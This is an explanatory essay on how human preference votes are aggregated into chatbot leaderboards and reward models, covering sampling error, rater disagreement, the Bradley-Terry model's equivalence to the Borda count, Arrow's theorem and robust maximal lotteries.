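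The base model or the choice of responses could also cause a poor match with one group, so a poor match does not prove that the raters came from another. A cleaner experiment would have two groups of raters judge the same responses and train one reward model on each group's choices, keeping everything else the same. Any consistent difference between the two reward models would come from the raters.

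An earlier paper, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), found that training models on human preferences improved their abilities in several languages but created disparities between English dialects and in how the models represented opinions from and about different countries. These results concern finished chatbots, whose behaviour depends on the whole training procedure, so they don't isolate the reward model's effect.

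### Ten reward models and one question

Researchers can compare reward models the same way they compare people, by giving them identical text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used ten open reward models to score possible answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each answer was a single token, a word or piece of a word from which language models build text. Sorting the tokens by score gave a ranking for each reward model.

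The rankings differed widely, even between reward models from the same developer. These differences come entirely from the reward models, not from topic mix, conversation history or response speed.

Several of the ten ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. In January 2025, models from one developer, Skywork, held third, fifth and tenth place. The third- and fifth-place models were two versions of the same 27-billion-parameter reward model, based on Gemma 2. The tenth-place model was smaller and based on Llama 3.1. The two Gemma versions share a base model and size, but the Llama version differs from them in both, so a difference between the Gemma and Llama versions would not show whether the base model or the size was responsible.

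One-word answers are also an unusual test, because developers train reward models mostly on full replies. A model may have learned little about whether "love" is a better answer than "life", so its scores on this question could differ widely from another model's even if both would score the same reply to a request for medical advice highest. The experiment shows that reward models with good results on RewardBench can still disagree elsewhere, but it does not measure how often they would disagree about ordinary chatbot responses.

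An automated judge also can't simply replace human raters. Hall reports that language models' ratings of political slant often differ from the American public's. Building a ranking with an automated judge in effect means choosing another population of raters, whose preferences come from training.

### How much people disagree over fixed responses

Zhang and colleagues' survey provides one estimate of the size of the judge effect, in how often participants picked Llama's default answer. The next table converts these shares into rating points, on the assumption that the other three responses were equally strong and that choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula:

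| Country | Chose the default answer | Default's win rate against one alternative | Default's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 82% | 269 |
| Italy | 53% | 77% | 212 |
| France | 51% | 76% | 198 |
| Brazil | 45% | 71% | 156 |
| India | 35% | 62% | 83 |

The default answer led its average competitor in every country, but its lead was about 185 points larger among American judges than among Indian judges, even though both groups judged responses with the same content. By comparison, the typical effect of profession on Showdown was around 10 points after controlling for topic.

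The gap between the US and India may have little to do with values. The default response usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values. If Indian participants had avoided it for that reason, they should also have picked the traditional and survival responses more often than Americans did, but the distributions for the two countries were similar. Language is a more likely cause. Half of the Indian participants read the responses in Hindi, translated from English, and a default that sounds natural in English may be less appealing in translation.

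Disagreement also depends on the subject. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts. The prompts covered subjects on which people might want different behaviour from a chatbot. Three of the responses represented different opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its chatbots should behave.

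The participants agreed with this automated ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on prompts about honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. It was lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The automated judge was trained on human preference data, so part of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the text of the Model Spec.

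OpenAI reports the 80% agreement for all participants together and leaves disagreement among them to future research. The average limits how far a large group could have differed from the rest. If half of the participants agreed with the automated ranking every time, the other half must have agreed 60% of the time. A small group could have differed much more. One tenth of the participants could have disagreed with the ranking every time, and the average would still be 80% if the rest agreed with it 89% of the time.

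To study why people differ, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used criteria that the same participants had rated or written for each prompt in a follow-up, *CoVal*. Some of these criteria contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to explain the relevant Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues conclude that when preferences split this way, there may be "no single stable target" for a score to predict.

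In a test with new responses, a score based on the criteria correctly predicted an individual participant's preference a little over 60% of the time, and the order of the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. Individual differences partly cancel out in an average, so a crowd's ranking can be fairly predictable even though many of its members would choose differently. The new responses were rewrites of an earlier favourite, which probably made them harder to tell apart than responses from unrelated models.

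Even a deep moral disagreement may leave the order of two models untouched. Hitzig and colleagues compared how two versions of GPT-5 answered a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay:

| Criterion | GPT-5 Chat | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages the parent to express unconditional love | No | Yes |
| Keeps a neutral, non-judgemental tone | Yes | Yes |
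| Affirms same-sex relationships as equally legitimate | Yes | Yes |
| Offers conversation starters and a short script | No | Yes |

GPT-5 Thinking meets all four criteria and GPT-5 Chat meets two. A rater who objected to the third criterion would mark both answers down equally, so GPT-5 Thinking would keep its lead. A rater who objected only to the unconditional love would score the two answers equally. Only a rater who objected to both the unconditional love and the script would rank GPT-5 Chat first.

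## How much of the movement is sampling error

A model can drop from third place to seventh in one group of raters without that group liking it any less than other people do. If the models ranked third through seventh are nearly tied, a different sample of the same group could put them in a different order. This happens more often when a group has cast fewer votes, so subgroup rankings would differ somewhat even if every group had the same preferences.

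### The votes needed to detect a small difference

If two models are about equally popular, a win rate measured from n votes has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Take a true win rate of 53%, roughly that of first place against fifth in Arena's November table. To distinguish it from an even split at the usual 95% level, the 3-point margin must equal 1.96 standard errors:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,070

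Showing that two groups differ by 3 points takes about 2,130 votes in each, because both win rates contain chance error.

| Difference in percentage points | Votes to tell a win rate from 50% | Votes per group to tell two groups apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,600 | 19,200 |
| 3 | 1,070 | 2,130 |
| 5 | 380 | 770 |
| 10 | 100 | 190 |

Even these vote counts are too low to detect a difference of 3 points reliably. When the true difference is exactly 3 points, chance pushes the measured difference below the threshold about half the time, so the study misses it. Detecting it four times out of five requires roughly twice as many votes.

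The HUMAINE study has far fewer votes per model than this. Petrova and colleagues collected 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons in each group, and each comparison involves two of the 28 models, so a model has about 130 to 190 comparisons per group on average. Its win rate within one group has a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points either way, and the difference between its win rates in two groups has a margin of 10 to 12 points. An average pair of models was compared only five to seven times in each group.

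### What a joint calculation recovers

HUMAINE's statistical model gives more precise estimates from these votes than separate win rates would, because it also compares models through their shared opponents. If A usually beats C and B usually loses to C, A is probably stronger than B, even if they have never met. When 28 models all meet equally often, this indirect evidence makes the estimated gap between two of them as precise as 14 times as many direct comparisons alone would make it. In HUMAINE's smallest group, it would reduce the standard error of the gap from about 160 rating points to about 40, assuming evenly matched models and no ties.

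The calculation also shares information between groups. It estimates the models' overall skills from all of the study's roughly 24,000 comparisons, which lowers the standard error of a gap to about 12 points on the same assumptions. A group's own votes are then needed only to estimate how far that group departs from the overall result, and partial pooling keeps the estimated departure small unless the votes support a larger one.

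A group's ranking is therefore much steadier than one based on that group's votes alone. But if the group has too few votes to show a disagreement, the calculation returns something close to the overall ranking, which can hide a real difference.

### Rank changes between identical groups

HUMAINE reports average rank changes of 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. These averages ignore direction, so a rise of two places and a fall of two places both count as 2, and chance movements add up instead of cancelling out. The averages would be above zero even if the groups had identical preferences.

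Suppose that k models are exactly tied, so that chance alone decides their order. Between two independent random orders, a model's rank differs on average by

(k² − 1) / (3k)

This formula gives half a place for two tied models, 1.6 places for five and 2.6 for eight. Many of HUMAINE's lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so chance could account for a fair amount of their movement. Chance would produce less movement than the formula suggests, because the group rankings and the overall ranking share many votes.

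Age produces about twice as much movement as ethnicity or politics. The groups are of similar size, so chance alone should produce roughly the same movement for all three. However, HUMAINE's calculation shrinks the age adjustments less when the estimated age differences are larger, which also lets more noise into the age rankings. Age probably has a real effect, but the published averages do not show how much of the 2.8 places it explains.

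### Shuffling the group labels

A permutation test would give the missing baseline. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains the method with twenty measurements in two groups of ten, whose averages differ by 2.34 minutes. If the group labels meant nothing, any ten measurements could have carried either label. A computer reassigns the labels at random, recalculates the difference and repeats this ten thousand times. Only 0.5% of the repetitions produce a difference of at least 2.34 minutes, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

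For HUMAINE's age groups, the test would work like this:

1. Shuffle the age labels among participants in the same country, keeping each person's votes together.
2. Rerun the whole ranking calculation, including the partial pooling, with the random "age groups".
3. Calculate the average rank change between these groups and the overall ranking.
4. Repeat this a thousand times and count how often the result is 2.8 places or more.

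Most of the observed movement would need an explanation other than sampling error if the shuffled groups typically moved by 1 place, but hardly any would if they typically moved by 2.6. Age is related to ethnicity and politics, so a stricter test would shuffle ages only among people who match on both.

Shuffling people instead of single votes matters because judgements by the same person are not independent. *GRASP* (2023), a method for measuring agreement within and between groups of raters, therefore reassigns whole demographic profiles, which avoids the problem of repeated votes in the test of professions on Showdown. It also corrects for the number of tests. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) likewise shuffles raters' politics and demographics to see whether groups agree more than random sets of people do.

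Both of those papers concern agreement between people who label data, not rankings of chatbots. Petrova and colleagues report margins of error for the models' scores but no shuffled baseline for the rank changes. The PRISM researchers came closer. They repeatedly drew 100 participants at random and showed how unstable a ranking from a group that size can be, but they did not test the regional changes against shuffled regions. HUMAINE's votes are public, so other researchers could run the test.

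A significant result could still come from age groups rating different mixes of topics, because shuffling everyone's age also breaks any link between age and topic. Shuffling ages only among people who judged the same responses would avoid this.

### Personal rankings for 115 users

Chance error is largest when a group has only one person. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked up to 20 models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users, using votes from 2023, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each personal ranking and the overall one.

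Gârbacea and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.43 between users' personal rankings and the overall ranking when they calculated the personal rankings with Elo, which updates the ratings after every vote. With the Bradley-Terry model, the average was only 0.04, and 57% of the users had a correlation below 0.1. They conclude that the overall ranking is "actively misleading" as a guide for most users.

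This conclusion is doubtful because each user cast few votes. Every user voted at least 25 times, and the average user wrote 59 different prompts. If each prompt led to one vote, each model appeared in about six comparisons for the average user and in two or three for the least active users. A typical user never compared most of the 190 possible pairs of models.

It is possible to estimate how well personal rankings would match the overall one if everyone had exactly the same taste. Assume that the models' true strengths have a standard deviation of 100 rating points and that each user saw every model equally often:

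| Votes by the user | Comparisons per model | Standard error of a model's rating | Expected correlation with the true order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 220 points | about 0.4 |
| 59 | 5.9 | 143 points | about 0.6 |
| 380 | 38 | 56 points | about 0.9 |

A few very active users raise the average, so the typical user probably falls between the first two rows. Chance alone would produce a correlation close to the observed Elo average of 0.43 for such a user, so that average is not by itself evidence that people disagree. If the models differed more in strength, the expected correlations would be higher, and personal taste could explain more of the gap between them and the observed value.

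The Bradley-Terry figure of 0.04 is lower than this kind of noise should make it. Both calculations use the same people's votes, so the lower figure cannot be a purer measure of their taste. If those votes contained almost no trace of the overall order, the Elo correlation could not have been 0.43.

Sparse data are a likely explanation. If a model wins all its comparisons with a user, its best-fitting Bradley-Terry strength is infinite, and if it loses them all, the best fit is minus infinity. A model that meets three equally strong opponents has a 25% chance of winning or losing all three. Its position then depends on a few lucky or unlucky votes and on how the software handles infinite estimates. Elo avoids such estimates because it starts every model at the same rating and moves it by at most 32 points per vote.

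Gârbacea and colleagues suggest the opposite, that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to personal preferences and that Elo smooths them towards the aggregate. However, a user's Elo ratings are based only on that user's votes, so small updates keep the models' ratings closer to equal rather than moving them towards other people's preferences.

The researchers tested whether the average correlations differed from zero, and found that the Elo average clearly did but the Bradley-Terry average did not. But zero is the wrong baseline here, because a personal ranking can look random either when the person has unusual taste or when there are too few votes. As with Zhang and colleagues' survey, comparing two halves of each person's votes would help to tell these apart. Drawing 59 votes at random from everyone's votes and comparing the resulting ranking with the overall one would show what correlation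 to expect without stable personal differences.

Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted users' ratings of the models from the topics and style of their prompts. Their error was 35% smaller for Elo and 12% smaller for Bradley-Terry than if they had predicted the average ratings for everybody. This is better evidence that users differ systematically, but it comes from only 18 validation users, whose results the researchers also used to choose the prediction model's design. The improvement could well be smaller for new users.

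### Two votes out of 57,477

A ranking based on many thousands of votes can also depend on very few of them. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking exactly. This method can miss smaller sets, but the recalculation confirms any change of leader it finds.

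| Source of the comparisons | Removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| Professional tennis matches | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, judged by people | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena's data changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In those votes, the version originally in second place had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect because a Bradley-Terry calculation adjusts a model's rating according to the difference between the actual result and the predicted one. A loss that had a 10% chance of happening therefore counts almost twice as much as a loss to an equally rated model.

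This test measures the worst case, while sampling error is the typical variation due to chance. Removing two random votes would almost never change the leader. The result mainly shows that the two GPT-4 versions were nearly tied. For a model with 5,000 comparisons, removing two big upsets raises its rating by about 0.3 points, while the standard error is about 5 points, so a lead that disappears after this was too small to show which model people preferred.

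Huang and colleagues attribute the greater stability of MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions, to its expert judges and carefully designed prompts. A large gap between the models could explain the stability equally well, since MT-bench compares only six models and its top two were GPT-4 and the first version of Claude. The basketball results support this second explanation, because the basketball ranking involves no inexpert voters yet is more fragile than the rankings on most of the chatbot platforms.

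Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 about the two decisive votes, and it classified both as atypical of what users prefer. Some atypical votes are careless clicks, but others come from people with unusual tastes. The researchers recommend asking voters how confident they are, which could help distinguish careless votes from unusual tastes. They also recommend filtering out uninformative prompts. That would make a ranking steadier, but if it removed subjective requests such as poetry, it would also remove some of the disagreements that a study of different raters is meant to measure.

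### Training a chatbot on one person's ratings

If people have stable tastes of their own, a chatbot trained on one person's ratings should please that person more than a chatbot trained on everyone's ratings. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inviting back 530 of the original PRISM participants almost two years after they had rated their first responses.

Each participant compared four models, without knowing which was which:

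- Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, without further training
- the same model trained on the pooled PRISM ratings
- the same model trained on those ratings together with a short set of learned numbers for each participant, which adapts its responses to that person
- an untrained Llama model with a description of the participant in its instructions

When participants saw one response from each of four models, they chose the personalised model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the model with a description 17.7%. These figures suggest that the personalised model would have beaten the pooled model about 53% of the time if participants had chosen between only those two.

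The study had barely enough data to detect the small difference described at the start of this section. Participants chose one of the two models in about 1,200 of 1,984 trials, slightly more than the 1,070 needed. The p-value was 0.045, or 0.054 after a correction for multiple tests. After longer conversations, participants did not rank either model first significantly more often than the other.

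Ratings out of 100 gave a somewhat clearer result. Participants scored the pooled model 4.3 points above the original and the personalised model 5.8 points above it. Training on everyone's preferences therefore produced about three quarters of the improvement, and a person's own ratings added the remaining 1.5 points.

The personal advantage might have been larger with more data. The original study collected only about 49 ratings per participant, so the training could have missed much of what made each person's taste distinctive. Tastes might also have changed, although 92% of the returning participants said their written preferences from 2023 still applied. And a model trained on pooled ratings can suit different people to some extent, because they write different kinds of prompts and it can respond differently to each kind. The small gain from personal ratings with this one practical method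 therefore doesn't show that people want nearly the same thing.

Participants were also inconsistent with themselves. They scored and ranked the same four conversations, but the model they scored highest was their first choice only 68.8% of the time. Some disagreement between two people, or between two groups, will therefore come from this inconsistency.

### Differences between people in the same group

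Demographic groups can look similar even when their members differ a great deal. Suppose that some people care most about accuracy and choose model A over model B 70% of the time, while others care most about warmth and choose A only 30% of the time. If 55% of one group and 45% of another belong to the accuracy-minded type, A's win rates in the two groups are

- 0.55 × 70% + 0.45 × 30% = 52%
- 0.45 × 70% + 0.55 × 30% = 48%

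The chance of choosing A differs by 40 points between the two types of people, but by only 4 points between the groups. Group membership accounts for 1% of the variation in that chance across people, and detecting the difference between the groups would take about 1,200 votes in each.

Prolific's finding that demographics explain only about 1% of the variation in how people judge is compatible with this account. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) similarly found that, in judgements of faces, art and jokes, people's self-reported attributes explained little of the variation between people. For faces, people mostly agreed on which qualities were attractive but gave them different weights. Chatbot raters could likewise all value accuracy and warmth but disagree about which model is better because they weight the two differently.

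Personal differences can also be small but consistent. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines how individual annotators explain their decisions. Its test shuffles the annotators' identities only among people who handled the same item, so differences between items cannot produce the result. Most of the individual effects were small, but together they were much stronger than in the shuffled data. The study did not cover choices between chatbots, but the same test would work on preference votes if enough people had judged the same responses.

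Kirk and colleagues found some evidence that a personal profile is a poor substitute for a person's own judgement. Chatbots instructed with only a participant's demographics received an average rating of 52, compared with 59 when the instructions also summarised the participant's earlier preferences and 65 for chatbots with personalised training. The chatbots that relied on these instructions gave shorter responses, which explains part of their lower ratings, so the 13-point gap does not cleanly measure what demographics leave out.

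The researchers also asked GPT-4o to play each participant, using the person's demographics, values and written preferences. Given the same four conversations, it picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. Yet its rankings, averaged over everyone, almost reproduced the participants' overall scores for the four models. Profiles may therefore be enough to estimate a group's preferences but not to predict most individual choices, partly because people would not always make the same choice again.

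Separating stable taste from this inconsistency requires many judgements from each person, preferably on responses that others have also judged. Voting platforms rarely have this data. Most Showdown participants, for example, voted too few times to show how much people within a group differ.

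## What a pooled ranking computes when groups disagree

More votes reduce sampling error but not disagreement among raters. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each chatbot has a single strength that is the same for every rater. If groups of raters want different things, no such shared strength exists, but the calculation still gives each chatbot a single score.

### Three models and two groups

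With only two models, the groups' shares of the votes can already decide which one leads. A third model adds a complication. Suppose that a share s of the raters puts three models in the order A, B, C, and everyone else puts them in the order B, C, A. All raters vote according to their own order, and every pair of models meets equally often. The win rates are then

- A: s against B and s against C, an average of s
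- B: 1 − s against A and 1 against C, an average of (2 − s)/2
- C: 1 − s against A and 0 against B, an average of (1 − s)/2

If s is above one half, a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers A to C. An option that beats every rival head to head is called a Condorcet winner.

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't look for a Condorcet winner. With balanced comparisons, it ranks models by their average win rate, and B's average is higher than A's until s reaches two thirds. If 60% of the raters belong to the first group, B therefore ranks first although most raters prefer A. The best-fitting strengths describe the votes badly:

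| Comparison | Actual win rate | Win rate from the Bradley-Terry ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

B leads A by 53 rating points on this leaderboard, so a reader would expect B to win 58% of the comparisons between them, but it wins 40%.

B could still be a sensible choice, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of the raters rank A last. Whether A or B deserves first place depends on whether a leaderboard should follow the majority in each pair or favour a model that few people dislike. Collecting more votes won't settle which rule to use.

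### Copies of the weakest model

Removing C from the table would put A first, with 60% of the votes. The earlier rule that removing a competitor can't change the order of the others holds only if the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes, and it doesn't fit these votes.

Adding models can also change the leader. Say that the developer of C releases several nearly identical versions of it. Every rater prefers B to all of them, so each new version raises B's average, while A's average stays at s. With k versions of C, A needs a share above (k + 1)/(k + 2) to rank first:

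| Versions of C | Share of raters A needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 8 | 90% |

In social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, rules that avoid this problem are called clone-invariant. Under these rules, adding copies of one option doesn't affect the others. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* points out that this matters for language models because developers can easily release many minor variants. Adding variants would usually affect a real leaderboard less than it does the example, where the two groups disagree completely about A.

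The ranking also depends on how often each pair of models is compared. If A and B were compared more than twice as often as the other pairs, A would rank first with the same raters. Arena's reweighting removes this influence. In a project that compares closely matched models more often, as HUMAINE does, it can affect the ranking wherever the statistical model leaves out some of the disagreement.

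### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the same thing happens when developers train a reward model on mixed judgements. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the training data, such as who the rater was. When there is hidden context, the Bradley-Terry objective orders the responses by a voting rule called the Borda count.

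Under this rule, each voter gives an option one point for every rival ranked below it. If 60 raters order the three models A, B, C and 40 order them B, C, A, the points are

- A: 60 × 2 + 40 × 0 = 120
- B: 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140
- C: 60 × 0 + 40 × 1 = 40

Dividing these totals by 200, the most points a model could get, gives the average win rates of 60%, 70% and 20%.

The proof relies on a property of the best-fitting strengths. They make each option's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. Suppose that B had won more comparisons than A but received a lower strength. The formula would then predict that B wins less often than A against every other rival, and that B usually loses to A. B's predicted total would be lower than A's, which contradicts the votes. The option with more wins must therefore have the higher strength. (Training often includes a small penalty on large scores,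 and the result still holds.)

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. In real training, however, developers have limited data and choose which responses to compare, and the network has to give similar scores to responses it represents similarly. The Borda count is therefore what training tends towards under ideal conditions. A leaderboard comes closer to those conditions, since it has few models and many votes, and estimates a separate strength for each model.

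Because the rule counts results against every rival, raters can help their favorite by misreporting how they rank the others. If the 60 raters who like A best voted for C over B, B's average would fall from 70% to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A in the lead with 60%. This is hard to do on a site that hides the models' names. It is easier for a rater who compares responses for a training dataset and can see which opinions each one expresses.

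### How much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues use an imaginary college admissions chatbot to illustrate another drawback. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If the developer trains the chatbot on their choices, it mentions the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

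Votes don't record how much is at stake for each person. If a response is worth 3 points more than its rival to half the raters and 1 point less to the other half, it is better by 1 point on average. If it is instead worth 1 point more to the first half and 3 points less to the second, it is worse by 1 point on average. Both cases produce a 50–50 split, so no calculation based on the votes alone can distinguish them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda order matches the order by average benefit if raters' departures from the average have the same distribution for every response and are independent between responses. The Pell Grant example fails this condition because one response matters far more to some people than the alternatives do.

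The researchers tested the effect of hidden context with a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard, so the type of prompt would not reveal which standard applied. They then trained reward models and gave them 187 pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. Each pair contained a safe reply and a harmful one.

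| Standard in the training data | Scored the harmful reply higher | Matched raters' choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both standards preferred the harmful reply almost seven times as often as the one trained on harmlessness alone. The disagreement came from different instructions rather than different groups of people, but the training data look the same either way.

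As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a range of scores, which is wider where judgements conflict. When the researchers judged each response by the bottom of its range, one version of the model preferred the harmful reply in only 13.4% of pairs, while still reaching 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. This rule lets a minority's strong objection count against a response. That is useful for safety, but on questions of taste it would probably favour inoffensive replies that nobody especially likes.

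### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Changing the rule cannot remove every problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual orders into a collective order can meet all of these conditions:

- it produces a complete and consistent order for every possible combination of individual orders
- if everyone prefers X to Y, the collective order puts X above Y
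- the collective order of X and Y depends only on how individuals order those two
- no single person's preferences always decide the result

The Bradley-Terry model, which acts as a Borda count here, fails the third condition because including C changes the order of A and B. Deciding each pair by majority vote meets the third condition but can fail the first. If a third of raters order the models A, B, C, another third order them B, C, A, and the rest order them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, so no model can be first.

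The theorem concerns all the combinations of preferences that could occur, so it doesn't show that every preference ranking is arbitrary. A particular set of votes may still produce a consistent order. In the example with two groups, the majorities form no cycle and give the order A, B, C whenever s is between one half and 1.

Arrow's conditions also assume that people only rank the options. Scores like PRISM's contain more information. Averaging them avoids the theorem if a score of 70 from one person means the same as a 70 from another, which is doubtful. Rules that choose one or more winners without ranking the rest also fall outside the theorem, although other theorems limit them.

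### Choosing a model by lottery

One such rule handles cycles by choosing among several models at random. It uses a maximal lottery, which assigns each model a probability so that no single model or other lottery beats it on average. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, no opponent can beat a player on average if that player picks each move at random a third of the time. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 100%. If a model has an exact copy, the two share its probability and the other models keep theirs.

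*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* illustrates the rule with three models and two groups of users. It describes preferences by margins, the share of wins minus the share of losses, so a margin of 0.6 means winning 80% of the time. The rows and columns of each matrix stand for models 1, 2 and 3:

| English | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

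| Spanish | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

The groups disagree only about models 1 and 3. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others, so their maximal lottery always picks it. Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle, and their maximal lottery picks each model with probability one third.

When the votes are pooled, the result depends on the English speakers' share:

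| English share | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 40% | 45% | 9% | 45% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The lottery's probability for model 3 drops from almost half to zero as the English share passes 50%, even though model 1's win rate against model 3 rises only from 49.4% to 50.6% between the last two rows. It would take about 27,000 comparisons of that pair to distinguish either win rate from an even split. The Bradley-Terry order is the same in both rows, with model 3 last. Model 3 has a poor average, but the lottery includes it when the English share is 49% because it is the only model that beats model 1.

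### Protecting the worst-off group

Robust lotteries, which the same paper introduces, reduce this sensitivity. The analyst sets a range of plausible mixes of the groups, and the rule selects the lottery with the best guaranteed win rate across that range. A number called ρ (rho) sets how much of the weight can move between groups. If ρ is 0, the range contains only the pooled mix, and the result is the maximal lottery. If ρ is 1, the range contains every mix, including those made up of a single group.

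For the English and Spanish matrices, with ρ at 1, the best choice is model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third of the time. The following win rates are against the strongest opponent in each group:

| Lottery | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Always model 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Each model a third | 30% | 50% |
| Model 1 two thirds, model 2 one third | 40% | 40% |

For instance, against model 3 among Spanish speakers, the last lottery wins ⅔ × 20% + ⅓ × 80% = 40% of the time. It includes model 2 because Spanish speakers prefer model 2 to model 3, which is the only model they prefer to model 1. No lottery can guarantee more than 50%, because its opponent could be the same lottery.

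The researchers applied the rule to 37,109 LMArena votes on 23 models, grouped by prompt language. English prompts supplied 26,172 votes, Polish 4,842, Russian 3,530 and Chinese 2,565. The maximal lottery for the pooled votes put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With ρ at 1, the robust lottery divided it among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

They also computed lotteries from 80% of the votes and tested them on the rest. As ρ rose, the win rate improved in the worst-off language groups and fell modestly in the best-off groups. The drop in overall win rate between the votes used to compute a lottery and the held-out votes also shrank, from about 6 percentage points for the pooled lottery to about 2 for the fully robust one.

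The HUMAINE analysis compared 15 models and divided raters by ethnicity and, separately, by politics. The robust lottery again spread over more models under both divisions. With the ethnic groups, the worst-off group's win rate on held-out votes rose while the best-off groups' win rates fell modestly, as on LMArena.

### Small groups and the choice of groups

The LMArena result doesn't prove that speakers of different languages want different models, because prompts in different languages may also cover different subjects, and some of the results rest on very few comparisons. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* lists the pairs of models on which the languages disagreed most. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, English voters preferred Opus in 54 comparisons. Chinese, Polish and Russian voters preferred Gemini, but in only 5, 17 and 10 comparisons.

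The paper reports a "reversal rate" of 47% for this pair. The rate is the chance that two randomly drawn groups favour opposite models, with larger groups drawn more often. It reaches its maximum of 50% when the two sides are equally large, even if each side's preference is slight, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean strong disagreement. If two models were equally popular in all four languages, English would still differ from the other three by chance about one time in eight. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so the most extreme few are weak evidence of a real difference.

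Noise is a particular problem for a rule based on the worst group's result. Suppose four groups have identical preferences and each group's win rate has a standard error of 5 points. The lowest of the four rates will be about 5 points too low on average, and the rule will correct for a disadvantage that doesn't exist. Partial pooling of the groups' results, as in HUMAINE's ranking, would reduce this error.

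The researchers provide a formula for choosing ρ when the groups' shares are uncertain because they come from a sample. For K groups and n votes, at 95% confidence, it is

ρ = √(K/n) + √(2 ln(40)/n)

With four languages and 37,109 votes, ρ is about 0.025, so sampling error in the languages' shares would justify moving only about 2.5% of the weight. Setting ρ to 1 is a decision to protect every group, whatever its size. The formula also treats the win rates within each group as exact, so it does not protect against errors in those rates.

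That protection can give a small group great influence. In the example with models A, B and C, the fully robust lottery is half A and half B as long as both groups exist, even if only 1% of raters prefer B to A. If ρ were 0.1 instead, that group's share could rise no higher than 11%, and A would get the whole lottery.

The results also depend on which groups the analyst defines. HUMAINE's raters divide differently by ethnicity than by politics, and a lottery that protects the ethnic groups may not protect the political ones. The political analysis included Democrats, Republicans, independents and Labour supporters, but not British Conservatives. It also mixed American and British groups, so some of the political disagreement could come from differences between the countries.

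### Representing groups that nobody has defined

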